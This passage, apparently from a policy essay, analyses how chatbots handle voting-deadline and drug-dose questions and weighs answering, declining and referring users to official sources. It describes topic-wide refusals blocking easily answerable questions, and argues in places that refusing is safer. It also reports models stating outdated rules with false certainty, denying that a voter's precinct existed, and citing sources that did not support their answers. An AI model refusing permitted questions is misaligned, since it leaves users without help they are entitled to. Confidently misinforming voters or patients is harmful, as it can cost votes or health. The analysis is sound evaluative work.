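de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, give a better idea of what goes wrong. In June 2026 they asked six models 15 ordinary voters' questions about each of ten states, with web search switched on. Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did best with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark worst with 61%. They chose states with recent legal changes and disputes, so the rates are probably worse than a national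 average.

Many errors were old rules stated as current. Arizona lets voters fix a mail ballot whose signature doesn't match, and five of the six models gave the deadline as five business days after the election. A temporary law had changed this to five calendar days. For an election on Tuesday 3 November, that moves the deadline from Tuesday 10 November to Sunday 8 November, so a voter who trusted the answer could have turned up two days late. De la Fuente and colleagues call the pattern "false certainty" and want models to express doubt when a rule is conditional, recent or local.

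Searching clearly works better than memory here. Only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, probably because the model hadn't searched. But among answers with citations, neither the number of sources nor their type was clearly related to accuracy. For example, government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and 38% of Gemini's, even though those were the two best models.

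States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's AI answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, and none in early 2026. This seems to contradict the points above, but the later round covered three states and mostly basic questions, such as the date of an election. At least 79 of its 402 responses were just lists of links, with no text that could be wrong. ChatGPT's answers also left out candidates for 89% of the questions about who was running for governor.

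#### Declining

Google tried refusing election questions on a large scale. In December 2023 it announced limits on what Gemini would answer about elections, and before the 2024 presidential election it extended them to AI Overviews and other products. Google said the technology was new and could make mistakes while it was still learning or when news was breaking. Instead of answering, Gemini often offered a link to Google Search.

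*AI doesn't have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that in January 2024, about 50 election officials and other experts tested five models through their developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. When asked where to vote in ZIP code 19121, a majority-Black part of Philadelphia, Gemini replied that no such precinct existed. This is the worst kind of premise denial because a voter who believes it may stay home, so a refusal would have been much safer.

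But refusing by topic also blocks questions that a model could easily answer. Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* reports that Gemini refused questions about the shooting under its election policy, though it was one of the most heavily documented events of 2024. In March 2025, months after the election, Android Authority's *Censorship* still listed politics among the subjects Gemini wouldn't discuss.

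Google has since moved most of the way toward answering election questions. In June 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reported a quick check in which ordinary Google Search still left out AI text on elections, while Gemini and Google's AI Mode answered. In September, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announced that Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews would all show polling places and deadlines. The data come from state and local governments and Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit that compiles voting information.

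Errors returned when models answered instead of declining. In a Forum AI study described by AFP, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the last day to request a mail ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline.

#### Sending voters to the official source

A model can also refer people to the election office, whether or not it answers the question itself. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, compare how companies do this, though they didn't test how well it works. Anthropic puts a banner linking to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service, next to Claude's answer. OpenAI uses Democracy Works' data in the answer itself. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says replies also link to official sites so people can check the details.

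States United favors banners because their links don't depend on the model getting its facts right, but the model's answer still appears beside the link. If Claude gives a deadline that is too late, the voter has to open the banner to find the right one, and people rarely open links when they already have an answer. Searching doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that its models searched the web for 92–95% of test questions about the midterms, yet one of them, Sonnet 4.6, gave accurate and complete answers only 64% of the time in the ten-state test.

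AI tools refer voters to official sources inconsistently unless they are deliberately designed to do so. In the States United study, ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88% of its answers about the nearest polling place but in only 34% of its other answers. ChatGPT doesn't know the voter's address, so it has little choice but to send them to the state's lookup tool for the polling-place question. In February 2026, Google began replacing its written election answers with lists of links. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but none of the responses marked which link was the official site.

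Citations to an official feed can also disappear. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes an audit in which people in five states asked ChatGPT whom to vote for. Before the election, 78% of the answers cited Democracy Works, and a week afterwards none did. The change is reasonable, as deadlines no longer mattered. The earlier citations are odder, because Democracy Works' data cover how to vote, not whom to vote for. Many of those citations may not have supported what the answers said about candidates.

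Giving a model the official text may work better than sending people to read it. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, reports an experiment with California voters around the November 2024 election. Voters who used a chatbot with access to the official voter guide were better at answering in-depth questions about the ballot measures than those who used an ordinary digital guide. This is close to a direct comparison of a grounded answer with a referral, and it favors the referral, since nobody had to be persuaded to open the guide. The result is weaker evidence about deadlines, which, unlike ballot measures, can change during a campaign.

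#### Comparing the three policies

A bare refusal scores 0. A refusal with a link to the official page is worth more, because some users will follow the link and find the right rule. The table shows what share of users must do so for the referral to beat an answer based on a search. The figures are based on the October error rates and on the assumptions that every answer without an error is right and that users who ignore the link end up no worse off.

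| Error rate used | λ = 3 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven products, misleading errors only (5.9%) | 68% | 27% |
| All seven products, all errors (13.9%) | 44% | 0% |
| ChatGPT, all errors (about 10%) | 60% | 0% |
| Claude, all errors (about 33%) | 0% | 0% |

Where the table shows 0%, even a bare refusal beats answering. In the top row, the 8% of answers with harmless errors count as neither good nor bad.

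Nobody has measured how many voters follow an official link when a chatbot gives them nothing else. They have more reason to click than someone who already has an answer, so Pew's 1% is surely too low, but 68% seems optimistic. So at λ = 3, searching is probably better than referral for an average product. At λ = 10, searching is better only if most of the errors are harmless. One argument for using λ = 10 is that a lost vote is hard to make up for, while a right answer mostly saves a voter a few minutes on the state's website.

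Refusals and referrals also serve voters who ask in Spanish worse than those who ask in English. For three states, Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

When asked for a voting deadline, a model should by default retrieve it from the election office or a maintained feed, give the date and the election it applies to, and link to the page. If it can't find current official text, it should give the link without a date, even if it could supply one from its training data. The open web is a poor fallback. Uno TV's *Revelan que la IA citó fuentes erróneas al responder búsquedas* (2026) reports that a research project, Caucus AI, built fake campaign sites that chatbots were citing within 48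 hours. The report is secondhand, but it is consistent with NewsGuard's findings on news.

The three positions nearly agree at these stakes, differing only on whether a model should answer from memory when it has, say, 95% confidence in the deadline. A threshold with λ = 10 (91%) would let it answer. The Arizona case is a good reason to prefer the sources-only view, because a model that has learned an old rule won't necessarily have less confidence in it.

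### The maximum dose of a drug

A user might ask for the maximum daily dose of labetalol, the blood-pressure drug in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. Participants in that experiment could barely tell wrong answers from right ones by reading them, so a model can't count on the user to notice a wrong dose.

*Declining.* If a wrong dose does 30 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 97%, and a model working from memory should usually decline. But refusing can also do harm, for example when someone has just taken an extra tablet and needs to know whether it matters. If leaving them without an answer does 5 times as much harm as a right dose does good, the threshold falls to (30 − 5)/31, or 81%. A reply that declines to give a number should at least send the user to a pharmacist, or to emergency help if they may have taken too much.

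The question about the maximum dose calls for a search, because the answer is a documented fact and search works best on those. In a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, Google's AI Overviews were better supported by their sources on health than on any other topic. But the 2026 PanCanBench results on pancreatic cancer showed that search doesn't improve answers to all medical questions.

The model could send the user to the official source, which for a medicine is the approved label or a pharmacist. A label is harder to read than a voting deadline, and it may list separate limits for tablets and injections, but the model can read it and quote the sentence that gives the limit. When people in the experiment by Irons and colleagues read the relevant paragraphs, they caught 81% of the AI's errors. With *c* = 0.8 and *r* = 1, the effective penalty for an error falls from 30 to 6 and the threshold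 from 97% to 86%. Fewer users would read the passage at home, but comparing two numbers is easier than most checks, so the true threshold could be above or below 86%.

Disclaimers such as "I'm not a doctor" are a weaker protection, and they may be getting rarer. OpenAI promised fewer caveats in its GPT-5.3 Instant update, though it didn't single out medical ones. A warning that appears on every answer can't show which answers are wrong. Even if it prompted enough checking to raise *c* from 0.01 to 0.1, the threshold at λ = 30 would stay between 96% and 97%. Losing a stock disclaimer therefore matters little, as long as the model still says when it has reason to doubt a particular answer.

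The question "How much labetalol should I take?" is underspecified because the answer depends on the user's other medicines and conditions, which no search will find. A model can quote the sentence on the label that gives the maximum dose and leave the user's own dose to the person who prescribed the drug.
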